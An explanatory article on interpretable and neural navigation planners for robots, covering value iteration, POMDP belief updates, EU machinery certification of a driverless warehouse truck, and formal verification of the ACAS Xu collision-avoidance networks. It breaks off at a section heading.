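# Interpretable and neural planners for safety-critical robot navigation under uncertainty

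## What a navigation planner does and what makes one interpretable

A navigation planner is the part of a mobile robot that chooses its route or its next movement. Delivery robots, warehouse trucks, drones and driverless cars all have one. For decades engineers wrote planners by hand, as search or optimisation algorithms that run on an explicit map. More recently researchers have trained neural networks to do some or all of this work. In the extreme case, a network converts camera images directly into wheel speeds.

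A planning error can drive a heavy robot into a person, so the people who build, buy and approve robots want to know why a planner chose a given movement and how far they can rely on its next choice. An engineer can find out why a hand-written planner chose a movement by stepping through its algorithm. A trained network offers little to step through, because it is a long list of numbers that nobody picked individually. Some researchers have tried to reduce this difference by building networks around a known planning algorithm. That may make a planner easier to read, but showing that it also makes the robot safer would take separate evidence.

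### From sensor reading to motor command

A robot carrying a parcel across a campus that it has only partly mapped might use wheel encoders to count wheel turns, lidar (a laser scanner) to measure distances to nearby surfaces, and cameras to capture images. Software uses these readings to estimate the robot's position and build a map, often through simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). The map may be an occupancy grid, which marks each cell as occupied or free, or a costmap, which gives each cell a graded penalty for crossing it.

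Planning usually happens at two scales, according to the survey *Motion Planning and Control for Mobile Robot Navigation Using Machine Learning* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2020). A global planner treats the robot as a point, searches the whole map for a coarse path with a shortest-path algorithm such as Dijkstra's or A\*, and passes the path on as a series of waypoints. A local planner takes the nearest waypoint, a finer map of the surroundings and a model of how the robot can move, and computes forward and turning speeds. Motor controllers turn those speeds into motor commands. Xiao and colleagues compare this to a person walking from her bedroom to the park, who plans which doors and street corners to pass in advance and deals with the toys in the hallway when she gets to them.

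Uncertainty enters all along this chain. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) begins with an office robot that sometimes stays put when it should move, sometimes goes too far, and sometimes overshoots its turns. It can also mistake a T-junction for an L-junction. The robot therefore has to estimate its position, and the estimate may place it almost certainly in the north-east corner but leave open whether it is on the fourth floor or the seventh. The campus robot also has space it has never seen, where the path may be clear or may end at a locked gate. Its sensors may also drift, meaning that a bias persists or grows instead of averaging out as ordinary noise would. A heading error of one degree puts a robot about 1.7 metres off its line after 100 metres.

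These errors affect planning because the planner has only the map to work with. Damm and Howard (2025), in *Kinodynamic Motion Planning for Mobile Robot Navigation across Inconsistent World Models*, found in data from an off-road vehicle that errors in the estimated position made obstacles appear slightly shifted or rotated from one map to the next.

### Planning when a move may fail

The standard model for unreliable movement is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states (here, the robot's possible positions), a set of actions, a reward R(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s′|s,a) that the action leads to state s′. The next state depends only on the current state and action. The solution to an MDP is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. A policy suits an unreliable robot better than a fixed list of moves because it still applies after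 a move has gone wrong.

Value iteration is an algorithm for finding the best policy. It gives every state a value, meaning the total reward the robot can expect from there onwards, and improves all the values in repeated sweeps:

$$V_{n+1}(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_n(s') \Big]$$

For each action, the algorithm adds the immediate reward to the average value of the places the action may lead to, then keeps the highest total. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less.

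A corridor of three cells shows how value iteration works. Cells A, B and G lie in a row, and G is the goal, with a fixed value of 10. A and B start with values of zero. Every attempted move has a reward of −1. A move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). In the first sweep, moving towards the goal gives B a value of −1 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 7, while A gets −1 because B's value was still zero. The second sweep uses these new values, so B gets −1 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 8.4 and A gets −1 + 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × (−1) = 4.4.

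| Sweep | A | B | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | −1 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 | 10 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 8.68 | 10 |
| Limit | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |

A move that works four times in five takes 1.25 attempts on average, so the limits are 10 − 1.25 for B and 10 − 2.5 for A. The table also shows that the goal's influence spreads one cell per sweep, so a goal 40 cells away needs at least 40 sweeps to affect the value of the robot's starting cell. This matters for any network that performs a fixed number of sweeps. The finished row is a small value map, which shows the expected future reward for each cell in the environment. A person can see that the numbers rise towards G.

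Programs stop sweeping once the values hardly change. For discounted problems, Kaelbling and colleagues show that if no value changed by as much as ε in the last sweep, the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most 2εγ/(1−γ) in any state. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.18. This bound does not cover the corridor, which has no discount. Its values settle because a robot that keeps heading for G eventually gets there. The chapter *Dynamic Programming* in Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook works through another undiscounted case, in which a gambler bets until he reaches $100 or runs out of money.

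All this assumes that the 0.8 is right. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) states that value iteration guarantees the optimal policy only when the transition probabilities and rewards are known. If the floor is wet and moves succeed only half the time, B is really worth 8 and A is worth 6. Using 0.8 anyway wouldn't change the robot's choice in a corridor with one sensible direction, but it could send the robot the wrong way when it must choose between a short slippery ramp and a long dry path.

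### Planning without knowing the position

An MDP can model any amount of uncertainty about what an action will do, but it assumes the robot knows its current state. The partially observable MDP, or POMDP, drops that assumption. When action a brings the robot to state s′, it receives an observation o with probability O(o|s′,a). The robot keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability to each state it might be in, and updates it in two steps after each action and observation. It first uses the previous belief and the action to predict the probability of each new state. It then multiplies each of these probabilities by O(o|s′,a) and rescales them to sum to one.

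$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s',a)\,\sum_s P(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of four cells. The goal is cell 3, and the other cells look identical. The robot moves in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction with probability 0.1. If it runs into an end wall, it stays in its cell. It is equally likely to start in cell 1, 2 or 4. It tries to move east and does not see the goal. It could have reached cell 2 from cell 1 (0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3), stayed in cell 4 by pushing against the wall (also 0.3), or ended up in cell 1 after a failed move from cell 1 or 2 (0.067). The remaining third of the probability is for reaching the goal, which the observation rules out. Rescaling the other probabilities to sum to 1 gives a belief of 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45 for cells 1 to 4. After a second attempt to move east without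 seeing the goal, the belief is 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The robot most likely started in cell 4, already east of the goal, and has been pushing against the end wall, so it should turn round.

A policy for a POMDP maps beliefs to actions, so it can send the robot to read a sign on the wall just to reduce its uncertainty. Finding such a policy takes a lot of computation because the tree of possible actions and observations grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead. Damm and Howard describe POMDP methods as often infeasible for long-range planning on a vehicle in the field. Many practical planners instead treat the latest map as true and replan when it changes.

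### Four kinds of planner

Planners differ in how much of this machinery engineers wrote and how much a network learned. The boundaries are soft.

The classical planner, at one end of the range, is a hand-written algorithm that uses an explicit map and has no learned components. *AirDreamer* (2026), a paper on drone navigation, describes the classical pipeline as interpretable and broadly effective, but computationally heavy and dependent on the accuracy of every module. Someone also has to tune the planner's parameters by hand for each deployment. To avoid this, *APPLV* (2026) uses a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text) to set the parameters, while a classical planner still computes the motion.

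A modular system keeps the classical planner and uses a neural network for perception or exploration. *Grounded Vision-Language Navigation for UAVs with Open-Vocabulary Goal Understanding* (2025) cites a design by Wu and colleagues for finding the place shown in a photograph. A network predicts where to look, while conventional SLAM and planning modules build the map and steer. An engineer can display the map and the path, but it is harder to explain why the network selected one doorway over another. Errors can still accumulate from module to module.

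In a structured planner, the learned parts sit inside the steps of a known planning algorithm. One example is the value iteration network (VIN), a neural network whose layers carry out an approximate form of the update above, with learned rewards and transitions. Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) introduce the VIN in *Value Iteration Networks*, train it by backpropagation, and point out that the rewards it learns need not be the true rewards of the task. An inspector can examine its reward map and value map, but the guarantee of optimality does not carry over, because it depended on knowing the rewards and transitions in advance.

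The neural planner is at the far end, a network that outputs movements with no planning step a person can read. When its input is raw sensor data, researchers call it end-to-end. The review *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) gives as examples ViNT, a single visual navigation policy for several kinds of robot, and NavFoM, which extends the idea across tasks as well as robot types. *Taming an End-to-End Autonomous Driving Policy for Urban Navigation of Quadruped Robots* (2026) reports that learned policies have increasingly replaced parts of the classical pipeline. A neural planner needs no hand-tuning and avoids the errors that build up between modules. But Xiao and colleagues write that even after hundreds of thousands of training examples, the cause of a collision may be hard to identify, which makes it hard to fix in the next version.

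The term "end-to-end" can be confusing because it also describes how engineers train a system. Tamar and colleagues train the VIN end-to-end, meaning that the error signal passes back through every layer, including the planning steps. *EXACT-MPPI* (2026) distinguishes end-to-end policies from methods that keep a model-based planner and learn some of its subroutines, but then describes NeuPAN, one of the latter, as "end-to-end model-based learning". To understand a planner, it is more useful to find out whether anything between the sensors and the wheels has a meaning that a person can check.

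### Readable by construction or explained afterwards

Engineers can make a learned system understandable by restricting its form from the outset so that people can follow it, or they can train whatever works best and then build a second tool to explain it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for the first approach. She writes mainly about criminal justice and medicine, and she says interpretability has no all-purpose definition. An interpretable model usually has a form constrained, tightly or loosely, to be useful to someone or consistent with what experts know of the subject.

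Rudin argues against explaining a black-box model after the fact. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model itself, and nobody would need the black box, so a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, a user can't tell whether a particular explanation is among the 10 per cent that are wrong. Even an explanation that always reproduces the model's outputs can use different inputs to reach them. Rudin also criticises saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network but don't show how the network used them. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look much the same on a single photograph of a dog.

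Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and people rely on those reasons anyway. The paper cites a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with saliency masks than with the black box alone. It also reports studies with contrary results, including one in which explanations made people more inclined to defer to the machine.

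This defence applies only partly to robots. A radiologist can study the mask and overrule the machine, but a delivery robot replans as it drives (Damm and Howard allowed one second per plan), and no one checks each plan before the robot follows it. An explanation produced afterwards can still help an engineer investigate a collision, but the engineer needs the actual cause, so Rudin's worry about faithfulness is strongest here. It is also hard to tell a good explanation from a bad one. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) tested common quality metrics on deliberately damaged explanations of models trained on tabular data, and some metrics rated the damaged version better than the original.

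Another objection to Rudin's position is more serious for robots, whose inputs are mostly images and laser scans. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) accepts that interpretable models can match black boxes on tables of meaningful variables, but doubts that they can do so on images and sounds. Rudin grants that interpretability is harder to define in computer vision, though she holds that designers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. One compromise is to let a neural network process the pixels and require every later step to be interpretable.

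Stein (2021), in *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments*, builds a planner of this sort for a robot looking for a goal in a building it has only partly seen. He asks that its choices resemble the ones a person would describe, that it look ahead with an explicit model, and that the model use only a few quantities a person understands. Each action is therefore "explore beyond this opening", and its expected cost is

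$$Q(a) = D + P_S R_S + (1 - P_S)\,\big[ R_E + \min_{a'} Q(a') \big]$$

where D is the distance to the opening, P_S the probability that it leads to the goal, R_S the further cost if it does, and R_E the cost of exploring a dead end, after which the robot tries the best opening left. A network estimates P_S, R_S and R_E from a panoramic image. When an auditor asks why the robot went left, the system computes how those estimates would have to change for it to go right, and says so in a sentence.

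In simulation, over 1,000 test runs in each of two settings, Stein's planner travelled 23.2 per cent less than a planner without learning in mazes with a painted trail, and 9.1 per cent less in layouts taken from university floor plans. He then took the 50 floor-plan runs in which his planner had done worst relative to the simpler one, and applied the change described in an explanation of one bad decision. The average distance fell from 124 to 94, compared with 85 for the simpler planner on the same runs. So the explanations carry information about the planner's choices. But Stein acknowledges that how the network turns an image into an estimate remains opaque. He adds that training for good performance may push the network towards inflated probabilities, in which case events given a 70 per cent probability would happen less than 70 per cent of the time. The simulated robot also knew its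 own position exactly, and Stein left open how well people can use the explanations.

### Inspectable, proved safe, reliable

Someone who calls a planner trustworthy may mean that people can inspect how it works, that someone has proved it safe, or that it works reliably in use, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

A planner can be easy to inspect and still behave badly, as Damm and Howard's vehicle shows. The algorithm is deterministic, so the same map always gives the same path, and an engineer can account for any path step by step. On a Clearpath Warthog, an off-road ground vehicle, successive maps differed in which cells they marked as obstacles, so the planned path switched from one side of a cluster of obstacles to the other and back, and the vehicle could not settle on a route.

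One remedy is to accept only paths that are clear in all of the last few maps. On 221 planning problems taken from the field data, doing this with three maps raised the average path duration from 33.6 to 44.9 seconds. A milder version, which adds a penalty for possible detours around doubtful obstacles, averaged 36.5 seconds. The stricter version guarantees only that the path is clear in the maps, so it doesn't protect against an obstacle that is missing from all three.

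Formal verification of a planner is a mathematical proof that the planner meets a stated property for every input in a stated range. Its value on the road depends on whether that property is the one that matters and whether real inputs stay within the range. Engineers can sometimes prove such a property for a neural network that nobody can interpret. For certification, an assessor must judge whether these proofs and test results together meet the stated safety requirements.

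Measuring a planner's reliability takes many runs on physical robots in conditions like those of the intended use. If a robot completes 100 independent runs without a collision, its true collision rate could still be almost 3 per cent per run, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence.

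## Certifying a driverless warehouse truck under European rules

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a driverless pallet truck in the European Union. The truck moves at up to 1.5 m/s, people walk in the same aisles, and a neural network chooses its route and speed. Before the first sale, someone has to show that the truck meets the legal safety requirements. The difficulty depends mostly on whether people's safety relies on the network.

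### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. The law firm Gowling WLG notes in *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) that there is no transition period, although trucks already on the market under the old directive may remain.

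The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and could increase a risk if it failed. Stopping the truck when somebody is in its way is a safety function, but choosing the shortest aisle is not.

For most machines, including driverless trucks in general, the manufacturer carries out the assessment and signs a declaration. Annex I lists the exceptions. Part A covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in. For these, the manufacturer must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for the work, which may examine the design, approve the manufacturer's quality system or check each unit. Part B covers more familiar equipment, including devices that detect people. Its makers can do their own assessment if they follow harmonised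 standards, which are European standards the Union has officially listed for this purpose, and if those standards cover all the relevant requirements.

| What the truck relies on to avoid people | Entry in Annex I | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional laser scanner and safety controller | Part B, items 15 and 17 | Their makers, if they follow harmonised standards in full; otherwise a notified body |
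| Learned person detector, sold separately | Part A, item 5 | A notified body |
| Neural planner built into the truck | Part A, item 6 | A notified body, for that system only |

The last two rows assume that the network counts as "self-evolving", which the regulation does not define. Manufacturers normally freeze a network's weights before sale, and a literal reading of the term would cover only systems that keep changing afterwards. Annex III gives this reading some support, because it requires manufacturers to consider hazards from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour during its life. Intertek (2025), which sells testing and certification, reads the term more broadly, to include a system that learned everything before sale if it can adapt its behaviour based on that learning. Gowling WLG also expects any machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions to need a notified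 body.

The European Commission is writing a guide that may settle the question. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a running account of that work, reported on 11 November 2026 that the drafting group had not fully agreed on its text about AI safety functions and that the notes on autonomous mobile machines were unfinished. The Commission's guide will not be legally binding, so a cautious manufacturer would plan for a notified body.

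The truck must meet the essential requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, whoever does the assessment. It must work inside a protected enclosure, carry devices that detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both if the risk assessment calls for it. If the truck needs a remote supervisor, that person must be able to stop it, and it must not run while the supervisory function is off. Faults and logic errors in the control system must not create hazards. A control system with self-evolving behaviour must also keep the truck within its defined task and movement space and be able to record data on its safety-related decisions.

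Some of the rules come close to requiring interpretability. Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must communicate to its operators "what it is going to do and why". A screen showing the planned path would cover the "what", but the "why" is much harder for an end-to-end network, given Rudin's objection to explanations produced afterwards.

The manufacturer must also give national authorities the source code or programming logic of safety-related software if they need it to check the machine. The regulation defines source code as unambiguous and understandable to humans. The program that runs a neural network may fit that definition and still reveal little about the network's behaviour, which comes from its weights. For autonomous machines that rely on sensor data for safety, the technical file must also describe, where appropriate, the system's limitations, its data and how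 the manufacturer tested it. That description would probably help an assessor more than the code.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have given the manufacturer a second set of duties. It can class AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of a regulated product. Machinery was among the products for which the Act's detailed requirements applied directly. These included rules on training data, logging, human oversight and accuracy.

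The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, amended both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. It moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act, so only a few of the Act's articles apply to it. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

The Omnibus requires the Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those in the AI Act. These must apply by 2 August 2028. Until there are AI standards for machinery, a manufacturer can follow standards written for the AI Act, and authorities will presume that the truck meets the AI-related requirements those standards cover.

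*Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German occupational safety body KAN, describes this part of the Omnibus as a late amendment that was long disputed. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* calls the result a two-year limbo for workers. That criticism is only partly fair, because the same Omnibus postponed the AI Act's own high-risk rules for AI in products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Under the new timetable, the truck's maker avoids those rules only if the Commission is late.

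In the article's example, an AI system controls a forklift's emergency brake and fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes. The driver and the safety representative have no record that would show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. However, the Machinery Regulation requires records of safety-related decisions by self-evolving systems to be kept for a year. These records serve only to prove conformity to a national authority that makes a reasoned request, and the regulation gives the driver no right to see them.

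### Stopping the truck without trusting the planner

The law sets goals, and technical standards turn them into specific design and performance requirements. The main standard for driverless industrial trucks is ISO 3691-4, whose second edition appeared in 2023. It requires the truck to detect a person in its path and stop before touching them, and this function must be dependable enough to meet performance level d.

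This grade comes from ISO 13849-1 (2023 edition), the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. Performance level d covers average rates from one dangerous failure in ten million hours to one in a million hours. A dangerous failure leaves the truck unable to stop when it should. A scanner fault that stops the truck for no reason is a safe failure. IEC 61508 (second edition, 2010), the general standard for electronic safety systems, has the same band for functions in frequent use and calls it safety integrity level 2. Besides a low failure rate, both standards require the designer to show how the system deals with its own faults and that engineers developed its software through written requirements, reviews and tests.

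In the usual design, a safety-rated laser scanner at the front of the truck sweeps a beam through a horizontal plane perhaps 20 cm above the floor. The manufacturer sets a protective field within that plane. When anything enters the field, a safety controller cuts the drive and applies the brakes, whatever the planner is commanding. A fault in the scanner triggers the same stop.

The field has to be longer than the truck's stopping distance. If v is the speed, t the reaction time of the scanner, controller and brakes together, and a the braking deceleration, then

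$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 1.5 \times 0.3 + \frac{1.5^2}{2 \times 1} = 0.45 + 1.125 \approx 1.58 \text{ m}$$

for a truck that moves at 1.5 m/s, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s². The manufacturer adds a margin for measurement error and worn brakes. At half the speed the distance falls to 0.51 m, so trucks often switch to a shorter field when they slow down for a narrow aisle. The speed measurement that selects the field then becomes part of the safety function too.

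An assessor can measure every quantity in this sum, and none of them involves the planner. The assessment of the stop would hardly change whether the planner was a classical search, a value iteration network or an end-to-end policy, so an interpretable planner gains the manufacturer very little for this function. A poor planner would make the truck stop too often, which would waste the warehouse's time.

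*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) covers the use of a safety function without AI to protect people from AI-controlled equipment. It also covers AI inside a safety function and AI as a tool for designing one. As a technical report, it gives guidance but sets no requirements, so a manufacturer can't certify a truck against it.

Its planned successor is a technical specification, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for the guidance part again covers both AI within a safety function and conventional protection around an AI system. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024, and a catalogue copy from January 2025 still listed it as in development.

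### Hazards that a stop does not remove

The stopping-distance calculation assumes a person who is standing still and already in view. If someone steps out from behind a rack one metre ahead, the truck travels 0.45 m before the brakes act and is still moving at about 1.07 m/s when it hits them. A person walking towards the truck at 1.6 m/s covers another 2.9 m in the 1.8 seconds the truck takes to stop. If a wet floor halves the braking force, the stopping distance grows from 1.58 m to 2.70 m.

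The scanner also cannot detect some hazards. Its beam passes under a load that sticks out at chest height from a parked lorry, and at the edge of an open loading dock the beam has nothing to hit. Warehouse managers deal with many such hazards by slowing the truck at blind corners, putting a barrier along the dock edge and forbidding people to leave loads sticking out. Where those measures aren't enough, a manufacturer may want to add cameras and a neural network that detects overhanging loads. Once people's safety depends on that network, it is part of the safety function, and on the broader reading of "self-evolving" the manufacturer needs a notified body.

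Stopping can itself cause harm. Hard braking can throw a load off the forks or tip a truck over on a ramp. If the truck has pinned someone against a rack, it has to back away, which it can't do with the drive cut. The problem is worse for other machines. A drone can't switch off its motors in flight, and a car that stops dead in the fast lane of a motorway endangers everyone behind it. (The Machinery Regulation excludes most aircraft and road vehicles, which have their own laws.) For these machines, the safe response depends on the situation, so it has to be planned. Either the planner or a software guard that can replace the planner's movements must then perform the safety function.

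### Why testing alone is not enough

If safety rests on a learned planner, a long record without accidents looks like the obvious evidence. Suppose that dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is then e^(−λn). At 95 per cent confidence, the upper bound on λ is the rate that would produce such a clean record only 5 per cent of the time:

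$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Performance level d requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Demonstrating this by testing takes about three million hours without a dangerous failure, which is 342 years for one truck running day and night, or almost three and a half years for a fleet of 100. A single dangerous failure during the test would raise the total to about 4.7 million hours.

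Even then, the result applies only to the version the manufacturer tested. Retraining produces a different planner, so strictly speaking the count of test hours restarts at zero. A clean record in one warehouse is also weak evidence of how the truck will perform in another with darker aisles or a different floor. Simulation can supply the hours cheaply, but they count only to the extent that the simulated truck fails in the same ways as the real one.

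Manufacturers of laser scanners can calculate a new model's failure rate from the failure rates of its components and the way they back each other up, so they don't run three million hours of tests for each model either. For example, a device might have two channels, either of which can trigger a stop. If each channel fails on average once in 100,000 hours and a daily self-test catches any failed channel, the chance of both failing on the same day is (24/100,000)², or about 6 in 100 million. That is 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. If 2 per cent of failures hit both channels at once, the rate rises to about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is still within performance level d.

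Nobody can do the same calculation for a pair of neural networks trained on similar images. Both may fail to detect a person in a dark coat in front of a dark rack, and no table of component data gives the probability of that.

### What an assessor can't find in a neural planner

The calculation for the scanner covers random breakdowns, such as a failed transistor. Software doesn't wear out, so its failures come from mistakes that are present from the first day and take effect whenever the right conditions arise. Assessors therefore examine how the engineers specified, wrote and checked the software, but they have little of this to examine in a neural planner.

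In conventional safety software, an assessor can trace a written requirement, such as braking if an object stays in the scanner's field for two sweeps, to the code that implements it and the tests that check that code. The manufacturer of a neural planner may well have a written requirement that the truck give way at aisle crossings, but no particular group of weights implements it, because training adjusts all the weights together to imitate recorded driving or to raise a reward.

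The planner also lacks a defined range of inputs. The scanner's maker can state the distances, reflectivities and temperatures at which the scanner works, and an assessor can test those limits. Even a small greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible values, and nobody can write down which ones show a warehouse. Formal verification also needs a defined range of inputs.

Nobody can review the neural planner's behaviour part by part. An engineer who corrects one function in a conventional program can examine that function and the code that depends on it. If the manufacturer retrains a network because the truck behaves badly at loading docks, the new weights may also change what it does at crossings, where it used to behave well. A structured planner is easier to review in parts because its reward map is separate, but the network that produces the map still has an open-ended range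 of inputs.

### The case for a structured safety argument

Some safety engineers think learned components could be allowed despite these gaps. They propose that the manufacturer write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a machine is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, takes this approach. It doesn't prescribe a technology, but developers must argue that they have identified and dealt with the hazards. An independent assessor examines the argument, and data from machines in service are then used to check its assumptions.

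AMLAS, a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, does something similar for a single learned component. Developers start with the whole machine's hazards and work out what the component must achieve to control them. They then show that the training data are suitable, justify how they trained the model, test it on data they held back, and check it again after installing it in the machine. ISO guidance on AI safety also supports this approach and describes properties of AI systems that can help build "a convincing safety assurance claim for the absence of unreasonable risk".

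A safety case can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose that once every 1,000 hours the truck meets an overhanging load that its scanner can't see, and relies on a camera network to spot it. To keep these collisions below one per million hours, the network must miss fewer than one load in 1,000. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 encounters without a miss would support that figure, and a test team could stage them in weeks. The scanner still detects people standing in the aisle, so the network's tests don't need to cover them.

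The weak points are now in the assumptions. Someone has to justify the figure of one overhanging load per 1,000 hours, which may be too low for a customer with a much untidier warehouse. The 3,000 encounters must resemble those in service and be independent of one another, so filming the same pallet from 3,000 angles is not enough. The developers also cannot assume that a network that misses a load in one video frame has an independent chance of detecting it in the next, because whatever hid the load is usually still there. But these assumptions are specific enough for an assessor to challenge one at a time, unlike a bare total of accident-free hours.

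The Machinery Regulation allows a manufacturer to depart from harmonised standards if the technical file describes the other specifications used to meet each requirement. The manufacturer could therefore submit an AMLAS safety case for the camera network. The notified body would have to decide whether the safety case is good enough, and it would have no agreed official guidance for this until the Commission's guide covers AI safety functions.

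## Proving safety properties of a neural network: ACAS Xu and later robot policies

Formal verification, which proves a property for every input in a stated range, works best on small networks whose inputs have clear meanings. The most studied example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its policy exists both as a table of numbers and as a set of neural networks, so one can compare what an assessor can check in each.

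### A table compressed into networks

ACAS Xu tells an aircraft when to turn away from another aircraft, called the intruder. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) lists the system's seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The system chooses among five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

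The designers modelled these encounters as an MDP and solved it by dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes value iteration. This produced a table with a score for each advisory in each of 120 million states. To allow for sensor error, the system averages each advisory's scores over several possible states, weighted by how likely each state is, and picks the advisory with the best average.

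The table takes up more than 2 GB, even after engineers thinned it by a factor of 180. Computers already certified for aircraft have far less memory, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. It needed only 2.4 MB, and its advisory differed from the table's in 2.02 per cent of states, but it took 50 times as long to run. They replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time to lost vertical separation. Each has six hidden layers and about 11,000 parameters.

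The first set of small networks was less safe than the table. In 10 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.85 in 10,000 with the networks and 1.47 in 10,000 with the table. After two changes to the training data, the networks' probability fell to 1.45 in 10,000.

### What an assessor could check in the table

The table's 120 million entries are too many for a person to read, but a program can check them all and list every one that breaks a given rule. The number of possible answers is finite because the system uses the nearest entry when a measurement falls between two. An engineer can also recompute any score from the rewards and transition probabilities, and can correct one entry without changing the others.

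A network also produces outputs for inputs between the table's entries, so checking it at all 120 million states leaves those inputs unchecked. Its weights also don't correspond to particular situations. When Julian and colleagues removed the weakest connections from their large network, the advisories changed at scattered points across the whole input range.

The networks were also harder to adjust. Designers tune the table with "online costs", penalties added to the scores while the system runs. One of them stops the system from ending a strong turn too early. The same penalties had less effect on the networks because training had widened the gap between the best score and the next best, so Julian and colleagues had to retrain the networks with the penalties taken into account. An inspector can still read five scores from each network, but can't assume that a small change to one of them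 will have the same effect as in the table.

### How a verifier covers every input

Most of the calculation inside these networks is addition and multiplication by fixed weights, which is easy to analyse. The difficulty comes from the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which computes max(0, z), so it outputs z when z is positive and zero otherwise. Fixing which case applies to every unit reduces the network to a linear formula. But n units whose case is not yet fixed allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

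Interval bounds can rule out one case for some units with little computation. The verifier uses the lowest and highest value of each input to calculate the range of values that could reach each unit. If that range is entirely positive or entirely negative, only one case is possible.

Consider a network with two units that sets a robot's speed in metres per second from the clear distance ahead, x, in metres:

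$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x - 0.5), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x - 1.5), \qquad \text{speed} = h_1 - h_2$$

An engineer wants to prove that the speed never exceeds 1.2 m/s when x is between 1 and 3. The input to the first unit then lies between 0.5 and 2.5, so that unit is always active. The input to the second lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so that unit could be active or inactive. These interval bounds reduce the possible combinations of active and inactive units from four to two.

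These bounds are too loose to finish the proof, though, because they treat the two units as unrelated. They put h₁ between 0.5 and 2.5 and h₂ between 0 and 1.5, which allows a speed of up to 2.5 − 0 = 2.5 m/s. But h₁ reaches 2.5 only when x is 3, and then h₂ is 1.5.

The verifier therefore splits the problem into the two remaining cases. If the second unit is inactive, x is at most 1.5 and the speed is x − 0.5, which is at most 1 m/s. If it is active, the speed is (x − 0.5) − (x − 1.5), which is exactly 1 m/s. Both speeds are below 1.2 m/s, so the property holds for every distance in the range. If the limit were 0.9 m/s, the verifier would find a counterexample, such as x = 1.45, which gives 0.95 m/s.

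Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) show in *Reluplex* that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known method may take exponential time in the worst case. Their verifier, also called Reluplex, looks for an input that violates the property, and the property holds if it can rule out every input. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities, by letting a unit's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU function and then repairing them. It splits a unit into two cases only after five repairs have failed to settle it. Each split also narrows the ranges of other units, and they found that splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

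### Ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks

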